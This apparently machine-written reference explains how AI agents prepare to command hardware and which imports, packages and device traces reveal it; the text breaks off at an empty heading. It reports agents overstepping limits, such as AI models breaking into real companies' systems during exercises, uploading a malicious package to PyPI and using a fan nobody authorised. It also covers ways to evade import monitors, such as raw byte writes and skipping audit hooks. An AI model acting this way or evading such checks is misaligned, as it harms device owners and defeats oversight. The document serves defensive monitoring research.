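# Code and dependency signs that an AI agent is preparing to command hardware

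## How software comes to move a machine

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands, writing code and calling tools. Much of that work stays inside computers, in files and web pages, but software also controls many machines, and an agent that can write a program to sort a spreadsheet can write one to turn a motor. A hardware command is a message that makes a physical device move, switch, change a setting or replace its own program. Before sending one, an agent usually has to write code or install software made for the purpose, which leaves traces. This reference covers the traces in code, packages and device access, and how much they reveal about what an agent is about to do.

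The devices fall into a few groups. Microcontroller boards, such as the Arduino, are cheap circuit boards built around a one-chip computer that reads sensors and switches things on and off. Robots range from small desk-mounted arms to machines that walk. A drone carries a flight controller, a small computer that keeps it in the air and accepts commands by radio or cable. Laboratory instruments include microscopes and liquid handlers, which automate pipetting. Factories, waterworks and power plants rely on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that run industrial machinery. Many times a second, a PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. These machines differ far more in the harm they can do than in how commands reach them, so a motor costing a few dollars can illustrate the process.

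### From a script to a turning servo

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn a hobby servo to 90 degrees. Hobby servos steer model cars and bend the joints of cheap robot arms. OpenMV's *Servo control* describes a servo as a case containing a motor, a gearbox, a sensor on the output shaft and a small driver board, which runs the motor until the measured position matches the requested one. In this example, a wire connects the servo to an Arduino, and a USB cable connects the Arduino to the computer the agent is working on.

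The agent first needs a library, which is ready-made code that other programs can use. Libraries come in packages, bundles that a single command downloads to a computer, usually from a public index. For the programming language Python, that index is PyPI. One suitable package is pyFirmata, which the command `pip install pyfirmata` installs. The same command also installs pySerial, a package that sends bytes over a cable. pySerial is an indirect dependency, meaning that it is installed without being requested because pyFirmata cannot work without it.

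The agent can then write a script of four lines:

```
import pyfirmata
board = pyfirmata.Arduino('/dev/ttyACM0')
servo = board.get_pin('d:9:s')
servo.write(90)
```

The first line is an import, which loads a library into the program. The second opens the connection to the board. The text in quotation marks names a device file, which Linux programs use to reach an attached device. A program writes bytes to it much as it would write to a file on disk. The teaching lesson *Serial communication with Python* gives `/dev/cu.usbmodem146301` as the name for its Arduino on a Mac, and a name like `COM3` for Windows. A script can also search for the name. The lesson's code lists every port on the computer and picks the one whose manufacturer entry contains "Arduino".

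The third line of the script sets up the board's digital pin 9 to control a servo. The fourth sets the servo's angle, because pyFirmata treats a number written to a servo pin as degrees.

The library then converts that last line into a message the board can use, following a protocol called Firmata. A protocol is an agreed set of rules for what each byte in a message means, and both the software on the computer and the program on the board follow this one. In Firmata, the command for 90 degrees on pin 9 is the three bytes 233, 90, 0. The first byte is 224, the code for this kind of message, plus the pin number, 9. The other two give the angle as a remainder and a count of 128s, so 175 degrees would be sent as 233, 47, 1. At the library's default speed of 57,600 bits per second, three bytes take about half a millisecond to send.

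These numbers have no meaning outside the protocol. *Serial communication with Python* uses its own code, in which a single byte of value 2 switches a light on, 1 switches it off and 0 checks that the connection works. The board ignores anything else. Someone who tapped the cable and saw a 2 would learn very little without the program at one end or the other.

At the far end of the cable, the message reaches the device's firmware, a program in permanent memory that starts whenever the device has power. Somebody must have installed the right firmware beforehand, a step called flashing. When a message arrives, the firmware in Wiring's *ServorFirmata*, for example, checks whether the specified pin has a servo and, if so, passes the value to the board's servo library, which sends an electrical pulse every 20 milliseconds. The width of the pulse sets the angle, roughly 1 millisecond for 0 degrees,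 1.5 for 90 and 2 for 180, according to Makeability Lab's *Lesson 3*. The servo's driver board measures the pulse and runs the motor to turn the shaft.

Very little along this path guards against a bad command. *Servo Control from pyfirmata + arduino* (2012), by scruss, caps the on-screen slider for one servo at 175 degrees because the servo began to growl past that angle. The limit exists only in that script, so another program using the same library, cable and servo could command 180 degrees.

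### Longer routes

Many devices connect to the agent's computer over a network instead of a direct cable. The agent's script then often sends commands to a wrapper, a separate program that communicates with the device on the agent's behalf. *Physical AI starts with connectivity*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, splits this work between two packages. One runs beside the robot and announces what the robot can do. The other runs beside the agent and provides a function called `invoke_device()`, which sends a request across the network and runs the matching function on the robot's side. The code that handles joints and motors therefore doesn't have to be on the agent's computer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is testing a similar approach with the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver for laboratory and factory equipment.

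An agent can also command hardware without using a hardware library or opening a device file. On 1 December 2026 Arduino (2026) opened a public preview of a service that connects agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, to a user's Arduino Cloud account. The service uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. Through it an agent can, for example, switch a greenhouse fan or change the target temperature. The user signs in, the agent calls a tool on Arduino's server, and the server passes the new value to the device, whose firmware must already contain code to handle it. Arduino expects the agent to ask for confirmation before it sends such a command, but warns that approval behaviour varies between AI clients and that users should check their settings before connecting controls to physical devices.

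PLCs commonly receive commands over a network too. A program on another computer changes a number in the controller's memory, and on its next pass the controller opens a valve or starts a pump. The code that reads such a number can be nearly identical to the code that changes it. Furze, in *Controlling Hardware with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a home version of this on an off-grid farm in Australia. Claude Code found the solar system's data on the home network and built a dashboard around it. Furze kept the dashboard read-only, but the connection also allows writing, so in principle an agent could use it to start the diesel generator.

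### Why the agent writes a program

Sending each movement itself, without a script, would make an agent far too slow to control many machines. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on simulated and real robots and estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the researchers had to pause the simulator between commands to test this kind of control. Results depended heavily on how the models were connected to the robot. Several models that wrote a Python program to balance a simulated four-legged robot kept it upright for nearly two seconds, while steering a ready-made controller let models complete real navigation tasks.

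Those tests date from July 2026, and models have improved since. Isola (2026) argues in the MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* that newer models such as Fable and Astra are starting to overcome the old objections about spatial and physical understanding, but still lists the delay between commands as a limit. A program running next to the motors avoids most of that delay, so for fast machines it makes sense for the agent to write the program, run it, look at the result and revise. A slow job, such as setting a thermostat or one servo, doesn't need this loop, and a single tool call may be enough.

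Agents need no special robotics software to work this way. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) used an unmodified agent framework, built for software engineering, to control simulated robot arms. The agent read the documentation, wrote a Python script, ran it, and used the errors and observations to write a better one. It solved 84.9% of the 120 tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of robot-arm exercises. This score overstates the agent's ability, because the simulator supplied the exact position of every object and handled the low-level motion. The researchers did not test a physical robot. For anyone looking for traces, the method matters more than the score, because every attempt was a script and tasks took between 2 and 26 attempts on average, depending on difficulty.

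### Ordinary users already do this

*Getting out of the way* (2026) describes how Rob Bercik, who had written software for 25 years but had no background in robotics, used Codex to get a small $415 robot arm moving. He had the agent set up an eight-year-old Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, as the arm's controller. The agent downloaded Python and the control software of LeRobot, an open-source robotics project, and put a good deal of effort into code to cut power if a servo strained. It then started moving the arm in very small movements. The serial link kept dropping whenever the motors ran, which Bercik traced to bugs in the code and probably to a weak power supply.

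When Bercik's Codex credits ran out, he handed the work to Claude. At one point Claude pressed the gripper against the table almost hard enough to pull the arm out of its clamps, then corrected the software without being told to. That night Bercik put out three blocks, told Claude it did not need to ask whether the workspace was clear, and went to bed. By morning all three blocks were in the marked area. He was pleased, but annoyed with himself for not setting up a way to review how it had happened.

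In a second case, Muhammad Zulali, a developer whose 1994 Jeep Cherokee kept failing California's emissions test, put a $3 Arduino between the Jeep's computer and his agents. Hackaday's *Reading Jeep ECUs With AI And Arduino* (2026) reports that the resulting tool reads fault codes and live data and can run actuator tests, which make individual parts of the engine system operate on demand. According to TechRadar's *Claude just reverse-engineered a 1994 Jeep Cherokee*, the agents also copied the software of the car's computer, found a California-only fuel setting and applied code that changed it. The Jeep passed about a week after the work began. Anthropic's staff had tried something comparable with a robot dog in 2025, and *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) followed up that experiment with newer models.

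### Where an observer can look

Anyone trying to reconstruct Bercik's night, or to tell in advance what the agent was preparing to do, could look at five points on the path from software to machine.

Source code is the most informative sign. The four-line servo script specifies the library, the device file, the pin and the angle, so a reader who knows pyFirmata can predict the movement before it happens. The list of installed packages is less informative because it would show pyFirmata and pySerial but not what any script does with them. It is useful as an early sign, though, since the control software on Bercik's Raspberry Pi was in place before the arm made its first calibration movements.

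The list of running processes, the programs active on a computer at a given moment, shows that a script has started, but the entry is often only "python" and a file name. Open devices are more specific evidence, because the operating system records which process holds which device file. A port in use can also be noticed more simply, when another program fails to connect to it. *Serial communication with Python* tells students to close the Arduino software's monitor window before running their scripts, which cannot connect while the monitor is using the port.

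Network traffic is least useful for the cable-connected servo, where the only traffic is the download of two packages. For the greenhouse fan, it is most of what an observer outside the agent could see, and encryption would normally hide everything except the address of Arduino's server. The agent's log of tool calls, if there is one, would contain the command itself.

Whether an agent's code can move a machine depends on where the agent runs. Many agents work in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, devices and connections their programs can reach. Unless the sandbox's settings allow access to the Arduino, the second line of the servo script fails and the servo doesn't move.

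Even a complete record of what the software did does not show whether the motor's shaft turned. Molloy (2026) observes in *Giving Claude Code a Logic Analyser* that a coding agent can write, build and flash firmware but "cannot see the LED", so he connected his agent to an instrument that measures the board's real signals. An observer who has only the computer's records has the same limitation. If a servo's wire has come loose, the script still finishes without an error and leaves the same traces as a command that worked.

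## What counts as preparation, and whose intent it shows

A computer's records leave open whether a motor turned, and also what the agent intended. Suppose an automatic check raises a flag, an alert for a person to read, because an agent has installed pyFirmata. The person could conclude that the agent can now move a servo, is preparing to, intends to, or is doing something nobody asked for. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and the install alone is weak evidence for all of them.

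### Capability, preparation, intent and authorisation

Capability means that the agent could make a particular device act if it tried now. It would need knowledge of how the device works, working software, a connection to the device and any passwords the connection requires. Installing pyFirmata supplies only the software. If the agent runs on a rented server with no Arduino connected, it is hardly closer to moving a servo than before.

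An agent is preparing to command hardware when it is removing obstacles to a command and will issue one unless something stops it. Calling its actions preparation is therefore partly a forecast. Many different sessions can start with the same install, so an observer usually has to see a few more steps before making that forecast with any confidence.

Intent means that the command, or its physical effect, is among the reasons for what the agent does.

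Authorisation means that somebody entitled to decide about the device has allowed the command. It depends on facts mostly outside the code: who gave the instruction, what it covered and who owns the device. A user's request is not enough, since users can ask for things they have no right to authorise.

### How to test for intent

Intent is the hardest of these to establish, partly because people disagree about whether AI models have intentions. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) avoid this dispute in *The Reasons that Agents Act* by defining intent in a way that an observer can test against behaviour. By their definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

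In the servo example, the agent runs its script and the shaft turns to 90 degrees. Suppose the shaft was certain to turn that far even if the agent did nothing. If doing nothing would then suit the agent equally well, it ran the script in order to turn the shaft. If it would still want to run the script, perhaps because its task was to check that the script finishes without an error, the movement was a side effect. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were certain to burn anyway.

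Steps towards a goal count as intended under this definition. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and even resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it would skip any of these steps that would happen without it. An agent can therefore intend to move a machine while caring only about what the movement makes possible.

Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) lists conditions that any definition of intent for algorithms should meet. One is that intent doesn't depend on success, so an agent that commands a servo with a loose wire still intends to turn it. Another is that an agent can intend only what it knows about or could know about. If an agent is convinced it is driving a simulator and a real arm moves, it did not intend the real movement.

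That condition makes intent depend on belief, and an agent's own statements are a poor guide to its beliefs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises, and said the models seemed to believe the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. By then its researchers had re-run the models from points partway through the recorded sessions, changing the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the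 attack, it went ahead much less often.

None of those incidents involved hardware, but the method should also work for it. An investigator could re-run a session with a line added saying that the arm is real, or that its owner has not agreed, and count how often the agent still sends the command. One run would not be enough, because results can vary between runs. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most re-runs.

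Re-running requires the full transcript and access to the same model, so it suits a later investigation better than a decision in the moment. The theory behind it also assumes more consistency than current models have. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test matches an agent's internal reasons if the agent is "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it picks the best action however its circumstances change.

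Someone watching a live session has to rely on something cruder, and an older definition of intention is useful. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes from Cohen and Levesque the idea that intention is "choice with commitment". An agent that intends something works out how to achieve it and tracks whether its attempts succeed, and both activities can leave traces. Persistence after a failure is probably better evidence of intent than any install. An agent that finds the port busy, closes the program using it, tries again and then checks the servo's angle has shown considerable commitment to moving the servo, while one that installs pyFirmata and then goes back to editing a web page has shown none.

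### Hard cases

In the most innocent case, an agent installs a drone library only to fix a type error. A type checker reads a program without running it and reports mistakes such as text where a number belongs. To check code that calls a drone library, it usually needs the library's own definitions, so the agent installs the package, corrects the line and stops. No drone is within reach, and the agent would have skipped the install if it could have got the definitions another way. A check on installs would still flag the agent, even though it has gained only one ingredient of capability and is not preparing to command a drone.

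A malicious user presents the opposite problem. Suppose a user with no authority over a site tells an agent to open a valve there, and says that the valve belongs to a test rig. The agent writes the program and runs it. It has the capability, has prepared, and intends to open the valve, but it doesn't intend the resulting flood because it doesn't know there will be one. It has followed its instructions exactly, so a monitor that looks for departures from instructions wouldn't flag it. The harmful intent is the user's, and the code may contain no sign of it. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes how a reporter making a documentary got four chatbots to help with an attack drone by calling the work research. Someone who meant to use the drone could have told them the same thing.

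An agent can also use a device that nobody mentioned. For example, a user asks why a greenhouse sensor has reported the same temperature all day, and the agent switches on the fan to see whether the reading changes. Like the coffee robot, the agent intends its action as a step towards its goal, which here is answering the question. Nobody involved is malicious, but the command was not authorised. This hardly matters with a fan, but the same reasoning could lead an agent to restart a pump.

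Anthropic's incidents are a real parallel that did not involve hardware. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI while trying to solve its assigned exercise, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task, and called the behaviour reckless. An agent driving machinery may be more likely to cause trouble through this kind of recklessness than through a hidden plan.

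Code can also give someone more control over hardware than anyone intended. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal set out to steer his own DJI vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Claude Code, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and he extracted the security token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries and gave him access to their cameras and microphones. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and told The Verge that he had broken no rules. He had intended to control only his own vacuum, and that was the only one he had authority over. Because the fault was in the servers, a reviewer who read only the assistant's code could have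 seen only a man connecting to his own vacuum.

In these cases, code and packages are reasonable evidence of capability and, when several steps point to the same conclusion, of preparation. They are weaker evidence of the agent's intent and very weak evidence of the user's. To judge authorisation, a reviewer needs the agent's instructions and some knowledge of who controls the device.

### The argument for watching code

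Even so, a sign of preparation would be worth having if it were reliable and came in time. The case for using imports and installs in this way rests on four premises:

1. Commanding hardware takes specialised code.
2. That code shows up in imports or package installs.
3. It shows up early enough for someone to act on it.
4. Work with no such purpose seldom produces it.

All four have exceptions. If they always held, a check on imports and installs would catch most preparation in time and rarely raise false alarms.

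An agent needs the least specialised code when someone else has already written it, as with the ready-made controllers that Berman and colleagues tested. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks when it could send speeds and directions to a robot dog that could already walk. When models had to send a robot arm every movement themselves, the best of them completed 5.5% of its tasks. The connection that makes a model most capable can therefore require very little code from it. However, the same researchers report that a general chat model can, on a good run, write and download its own tools to walk a robot dog slowly through a maze, which would leave plenty of traces. To find out which is more common, someone would have to collect a large set of real sessions in which agents commanded hardware and count how many used code on the agent's own computer and how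 many used only a tool call to a wrapper.

An agent that knows the Firmata protocol doesn't need to install or import pyFirmata. It can write the bytes to the device file with Python's built-in file handling, and a check for hardware libraries would find nothing. Published libraries save work, so an agent will probably use them most of the time unless it has a reason not to, such as trying to avoid notice. Researchers could measure how often such a check fails by giving agents the same hardware tasks many times, with and without access to PyPI, and counting the runs it would miss.

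The premise that harmless work seldom produces hardware code is probably true of work unrelated to hardware, with exceptions such as the typing error, but legitimate hardware work produces such code constantly. Bercik's robot arm and Zulali's Jeep could both have set off such a check, and if projects like theirs greatly outnumber the worrying ones, most flags will be false alarms. Anthropic's search for further break-ins gives an idea of the scale. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The value of each hardware indicator depends mainly on how often it appears in ordinary agent sessions, measured in a sample where somebody has established what each session was for.

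### Project Fetch and the time to react

The remaining premise is that the code appears early enough for someone to step in, but agents may now work too fast for that. Project Fetch, Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, is a good test of this because Anthropic ran it twice, ten months apart.

Anthropic's first *Project Fetch* report (2025) describes the first round, held in August 2025. The organisers randomly split eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Only one team could use Claude. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own program running on a laptop, and finally with a program that would find and fetch the ball by itself.

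Connecting to the robot was the hard part, because there were several ways to do it and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude discarded the easiest method too early, still had no connection by lunch and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. It got data from the robot's lidar, a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light, only near the end of the day. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone when staff tested it before the event, and it also got stuck connecting to the robot.

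The premise seems to hold in those conditions, because a team or a model that struggles for hours to connect may leave many packages and failed scripts behind before any hardware moves.

The second round, published in June 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. The researchers ran three trials in Claude Code with the model's effort set to maximum. One researcher plugged the laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The trials left out the manufacturer's controller, which the model could not hold, and did not time a person steering the robot to the ball using the program Claude had written.

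| | Four tasks that all completed | Five tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | not all completed | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 7 s | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it. Ilie and colleagues write that much of its code worked on the first try. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, so an observer had less code to find and less time to find it.

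Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and line it up to push the ball home, but it couldn't control the push well enough. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the whole task, and Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models very likely could too, with more time and supporting software. They reported results for Opus 4.7 rather than the stronger Claude Mythos Preview because their experimental setup and the way they ran Mythos Preview ruled out a fair comparison.

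The comparison with people is rough because it covers only three runs by one model and one day's work by two small teams of Anthropic employees, all on the same type of robot. A 19-fold gap is too large to be due to those weaknesses alone, but the exact ratio may not hold in general.

Neither round measured warning time, the interval between the first indicator and the first hardware command, but the task times give a rough upper limit. The five tasks included connecting to the robot's camera and lidar and writing a program to control its movement. If the first hardware import came near the start, getting from that import to a working control program took around 12 minutes at most, not counting any pauses between tasks. The true interval was probably shorter, since the control program was only one of the five tasks.

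Whether 12 minutes is enough depends on who or what has to react. An automatic rule that pauses the agent when a hardware import appears needs seconds. A person who checks a queue of alerts every hour would usually see the alert after the robot had moved. Twelve minutes is therefore enough for automatic holds and for people who are already watching, but mostly not for review after the fact. Any figure for warning time will also go out of date quickly, because ten months earlier the best Claude model could not connect at all.

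People had more control in the second round than its speed suggests. The model could do nothing to the robot until someone plugged in the cable, although a device already on the network would not need that step. The researcher also approved commands, and an approval request is a natural place to stop an agent. But people tend to relax this safeguard as they use agents more. Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a later test of whether models can fly a drone, notes that people approved nearly every tool call in the early days of coding agents and within months were letting them work with little intervention. It predicts similar pressure to reduce oversight once models can handle hardware reliably.

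The failed fetch might seem to leave some extra time, because a model that can connect to a machine may still need a lot of practice to use it well. The drone tests also suggest this. On four of five component skills, Claude Fable 5, the best of 15 models, matched or beat a baseline set by engineers working with coding agents. But in a real office it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone at it.

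But a machine can do damage without being used skilfully. In the first round of Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, with the other team's table less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. The command needed only a working connection, which Opus 4.7 now sets up in minutes. The most useful evidence on this premise would be timestamped logs from many kinds of device, showing how long after the first import the first movement command went out.

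## What imports and package installs reveal

The name of a library is often the first trace an agent leaves, and some names are much more informative than others. If an agent installs pyFirmata, an observer can guess that an Arduino is connected by cable and has something small to switch or turn. pySerial, which is installed along with pyFirmata, isn't enough to guess the device, because it can send bytes to anything with a serial port.

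### From general libraries to specific ones

The table lists some common Python hardware libraries, roughly from the least specific to the most.

| Install name | Import name | What it reaches | Common harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyserial | `serial` | anything on a serial port | reading a GPS receiver |
| pyusb | `usb` | any USB device | label printers, scales |
| python-can | `can` | devices on a CAN bus | logging a car's engine data |
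| pymodbus | `pymodbus` | PLCs, meters, solar inverters | home energy dashboards |
| asyncua | `asyncua` | industrial equipment with OPC UA | factory dashboards |
| python-snap7 | `s7` or `snap7` | Siemens S7 PLCs | copying production figures to a database |
| (part of ROS 2) | `rclpy` | robots running ROS 2 | coursework, simulation |
| pymavlink | `pymavlink` | drones and other vehicles using MAVLink | studying flight logs |
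| mavsdk | `mavsdk` | drones using MAVLink | test flights in a simulator |
| xarm-python-sdk | `xarm` | UFACTORY robot arms | programming one's own arm |
| bosdyn-client | `bosdyn.client` | Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot | collecting inspection photos |

pySerial, PyUSB and python-can only carry messages. A CAN bus, for example, is a pair of wires through which the small computers in a car, or the motors in some robots, exchange short messages. python-can sends a request for the engine temperature in the same way as a command to a motor. An import of one of these libraries suggests that a device is involved, but hardly narrows down which.

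Industrial libraries implement particular protocols. pymodbus handles Modbus, a 1979 protocol in which programs read or change a device's values by register number. Electricity meters and pump controllers both use Modbus, so the import doesn't identify the device. OPC UA is a newer standard in which equipment publishes a list of its values, often with readable names. A reviewer will understand a script that changes "Pump1.Speed" more easily than one that changes register 12. python-snap7 narrows the possibilities to one manufacturer's controllers, though these are used in places as different as bakeries and power stations.

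rclpy is the Python library for ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, which is middleware that passes messages between a robot's separate programs. To move a wheeled robot, a program that uses rclpy publishes a speed on a named channel, and the wheels turn only if another program reads that channel and drives the motors. A lot of ROS code never runs on a robot, because students and researchers use it with simulators or recorded camera footage.

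PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source flight-control programs, use the MAVLink protocol. The pymavlink library builds and decodes individual MAVLink messages, but some people install it only to read logs after a flight. MAVSDK works at a higher level, with separate functions for arming the motors, taking off and flying to a position. Manufacturers' software development kits (SDKs), such as those for the UFACTORY arms and Spot, are usually the most specific signs.

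A more specific library is better evidence because it narrows down which device the agent might be preparing to command, and because it is less likely to have been installed for an unrelated project. Dozens of packages install pySerial as an indirect dependency, but few people would have bosdyn-client installed unless they were planning to use the Spot robot. A library's specificity doesn't show how dangerous the hardware is, though. An SDK for a toy drone identifies its target almost perfectly, while pymodbus works with many kinds of equipment and could be controlling a pump in a chemical plant.

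A list of specific libraries is also hard to keep complete, because so many manufacturers publish their own. Checking for general libraries catches some of the specific ones that depend on them, such as pyFirmata, which depends on pySerial, but not all. According to python-snap7's *Installation*, the core package needs no other packages. pySerial comes only with an optional extra for connecting to S7-200 controllers over a serial cable. A check limited to general libraries would therefore miss an ordinary install of python-snap7, the main Python library for Siemens controllers.

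### Reading and writing with the same import

No import shows whether a program will read from a machine or command it. This short script uses python-snap7:

```
from s7 import Client
plc = Client()
plc.connect("10.0.0.5", 0, 1)
target = plc.db_read(1, 0, 4)
```

The script connects to a controller at 10.0.0.5 and reads four bytes from data block 1, an area of the controller's memory. If those bytes held the target level for a water tank, changing the last line to `plc.db_write(1, 0, bytearray(4))` would make the script set the target to zero, with the same package, import and connection.

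A check that looks at function names as well as imports would detect the difference. It would work for pymodbus too, where `read_holding_registers` reads values and `write_register` changes one. It mostly fails with pySerial, where `write` only sends bytes. Many instruments return a measurement only after a program requests it, so a script that only logs temperature may call `write` every second. A reviewer would have to know what the bytes mean to that device to tell a request from a command.

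Specific libraries therefore help twice, by narrowing down the device and by giving their functions names that a reviewer can interpret.

### Where to look for a library, and what goes wrong

An observer can find a library's name in the project's dependency files, the computer's list of installed packages, the source code, or the memory of a running program.

Python projects usually list the packages they need in a file such as `requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml`, so a hardware library may appear there before anyone downloads it. But these lists go out of date. A project may still list pymodbus years after someone deleted the code that used it, and an agent that types an install command may never add the package to the list. Many projects also keep a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, so finding pySerial there with a text search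 doesn't show whether anybody chose it.

Pip, Python's standard installer, marks the installed packages that a person or an agent requested by name. It adds an empty file called `REQUESTED` to each one's records and leaves the file out for packages that came as dependencies. In the servo example, pyFirmata would have the file but pySerial would not. The command `pip show pyserial` also lists the installed packages that need pySerial.

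A list of installed packages doesn't by itself show what the agent did, because ready-made robotics systems come with hardware libraries already installed. A check should therefore compare the list before and after the session. It also has to cover more than pip, because rclpy is normally installed with the rest of ROS 2 through the operating system's package manager, and an agent can copy a library's source code into its project folder without installing anything.

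Import statements are closer to actual use than package installs, because they load a library into a particular program. Searching for them by name is difficult because a package's import name can differ from its install name. The package pyserial loads with `import serial`, but PyPI also has an unrelated package whose install name is serial, which converts data to and from formats such as JSON. A check that treats the two names as the same will raise false alarms about the JSON package, and one that searches code for "pyserial" will miss nearly every script that uses a serial port. python-snap7 can be imported as `s7`, which its *Introduction* recommends for new projects, or as `snap7`, which is kept for older code, so a search for `import snap7` would miss scripts that use the recommended name. Python 3.10 and later include a function, `packages_distributions`, that matches import names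 to install names for everything installed on a computer.

An import may also have no effect. Programmers often leave imports behind after deleting the code that needed them, and automatic code checkers can find these leftovers. It is harder to tell whether code will ever run. Many programs have optional hardware support, with an import that takes effect only if the library is installed. Other imports are in test files, or in functions that nothing calls. A search of saved files can also miss an import that does run, because an agent can pass a few lines of code straight to Python without saving them. The import then appears only in the log of the agent's commands.

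A running program is the best evidence that code was executed as well as written. On Linux, `/proc/<number>/maps` lists the compiled libraries that a process has in memory, where `<number>` is the process's number. Windows tools can list a program's DLLs (dynamic-link libraries). These lists can rule out code that never ran, but not unused imports, because Python loads an imported library even if the script never uses it. A check that runs once a minute would also usually miss the servo script, which can finish within a few seconds.

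The most serious gap in this method is that it misses libraries written entirely in Python. Python reads their files and then closes them, so they don't appear among the compiled libraries in memory. Python's audit hooks can report every import as it happens, including imports of these libraries. But somebody has to set up the hook before the script starts, and an agent with full control of the computer could start Python without it.

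### The warning about Siemens controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were preparing to interfere with Siemens controllers in American plants, and recommended this kind of check. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), covers five families of S7 controller, including safety models, which shut machinery down when something goes dangerously wrong. The most targeted sectors are manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

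The attackers use internet-scanning services such as Censys and ZoomEye to find controllers that anyone online can reach. They look for outdated software and missing or default passwords. They then use AI to write Python scripts that use python-snap7 or `snap7.dll`, the compiled library behind its older versions. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, settings and ladder logic, the program that runs the machinery. The attackers disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

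The agencies believe the attackers are reading from the controllers now to prepare for disruptive writes later, and are testing their methods on particular models. The advisory doesn't name the attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, which dates the advisory to 19 August, connects the activity with reports earlier that month of suspected Iranian attacks on water systems in several states. 1898 & Co.'s *Active threat targeting Siemens S7 series programmable logic controllers* notes that the advisory describes no newly discovered flaw. The attackers have become more capable because AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed to write a working script.

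Among many other measures, the agencies tell plant owners to look for `snap7.dll` outside approved engineering workstations (the computers engineers use to program the controllers), Python scripts that use the S7 protocol, and unauthorised monitoring software. They also advise watching for Python processes that load `snap7.dll` on the engineering workstations.

This advice depends heavily on where the library is found. A plant can list its approved workstations, and its engineers mostly program the controllers with Siemens' own software. The library has few innocent explanations on a computer in the accounts department. The agencies also add other context, such as writes outside scheduled maintenance and changes that match no work order. Someone monitoring coding agents on thousands of developers' laptops has no list of approved machines and no work orders, so the same import is much weaker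 evidence.

The advisory shows that some people preparing to command hardware without permission use published libraries, even when an AI could write the protocol code for them. This supports the premise that preparation shows up in imports at least some of the time. The advisory can't show how often, because NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA don't report how many attackers used snap7, how many used something else, or how many legitimate tools the same check would flag. They also don't say whether an AI agent ran any of the scripts or people ran scripts an AI wrote.

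A plant's owner may be unable to see what a script imports, because an attacker who finds a controller on the open internet can run the script on their own computer. The owner would see only network traffic to port 102, where S7 controllers listen for connections. In that case, checking imports is useful mainly to whoever runs the AI or the computer on which it writes the code.

A disguised script can also be hard to tell from a genuine monitoring tool, which can use the same library and read the same memory. If the agencies are right about the attackers' plans, the attackers prepare by reading, so a script that only reads could still be part of an attack. A reviewer deciding whether to dismiss a flag would do better to check whether the owner knows about the tool than whether the script only reads.

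### How quickly a file name goes out of date

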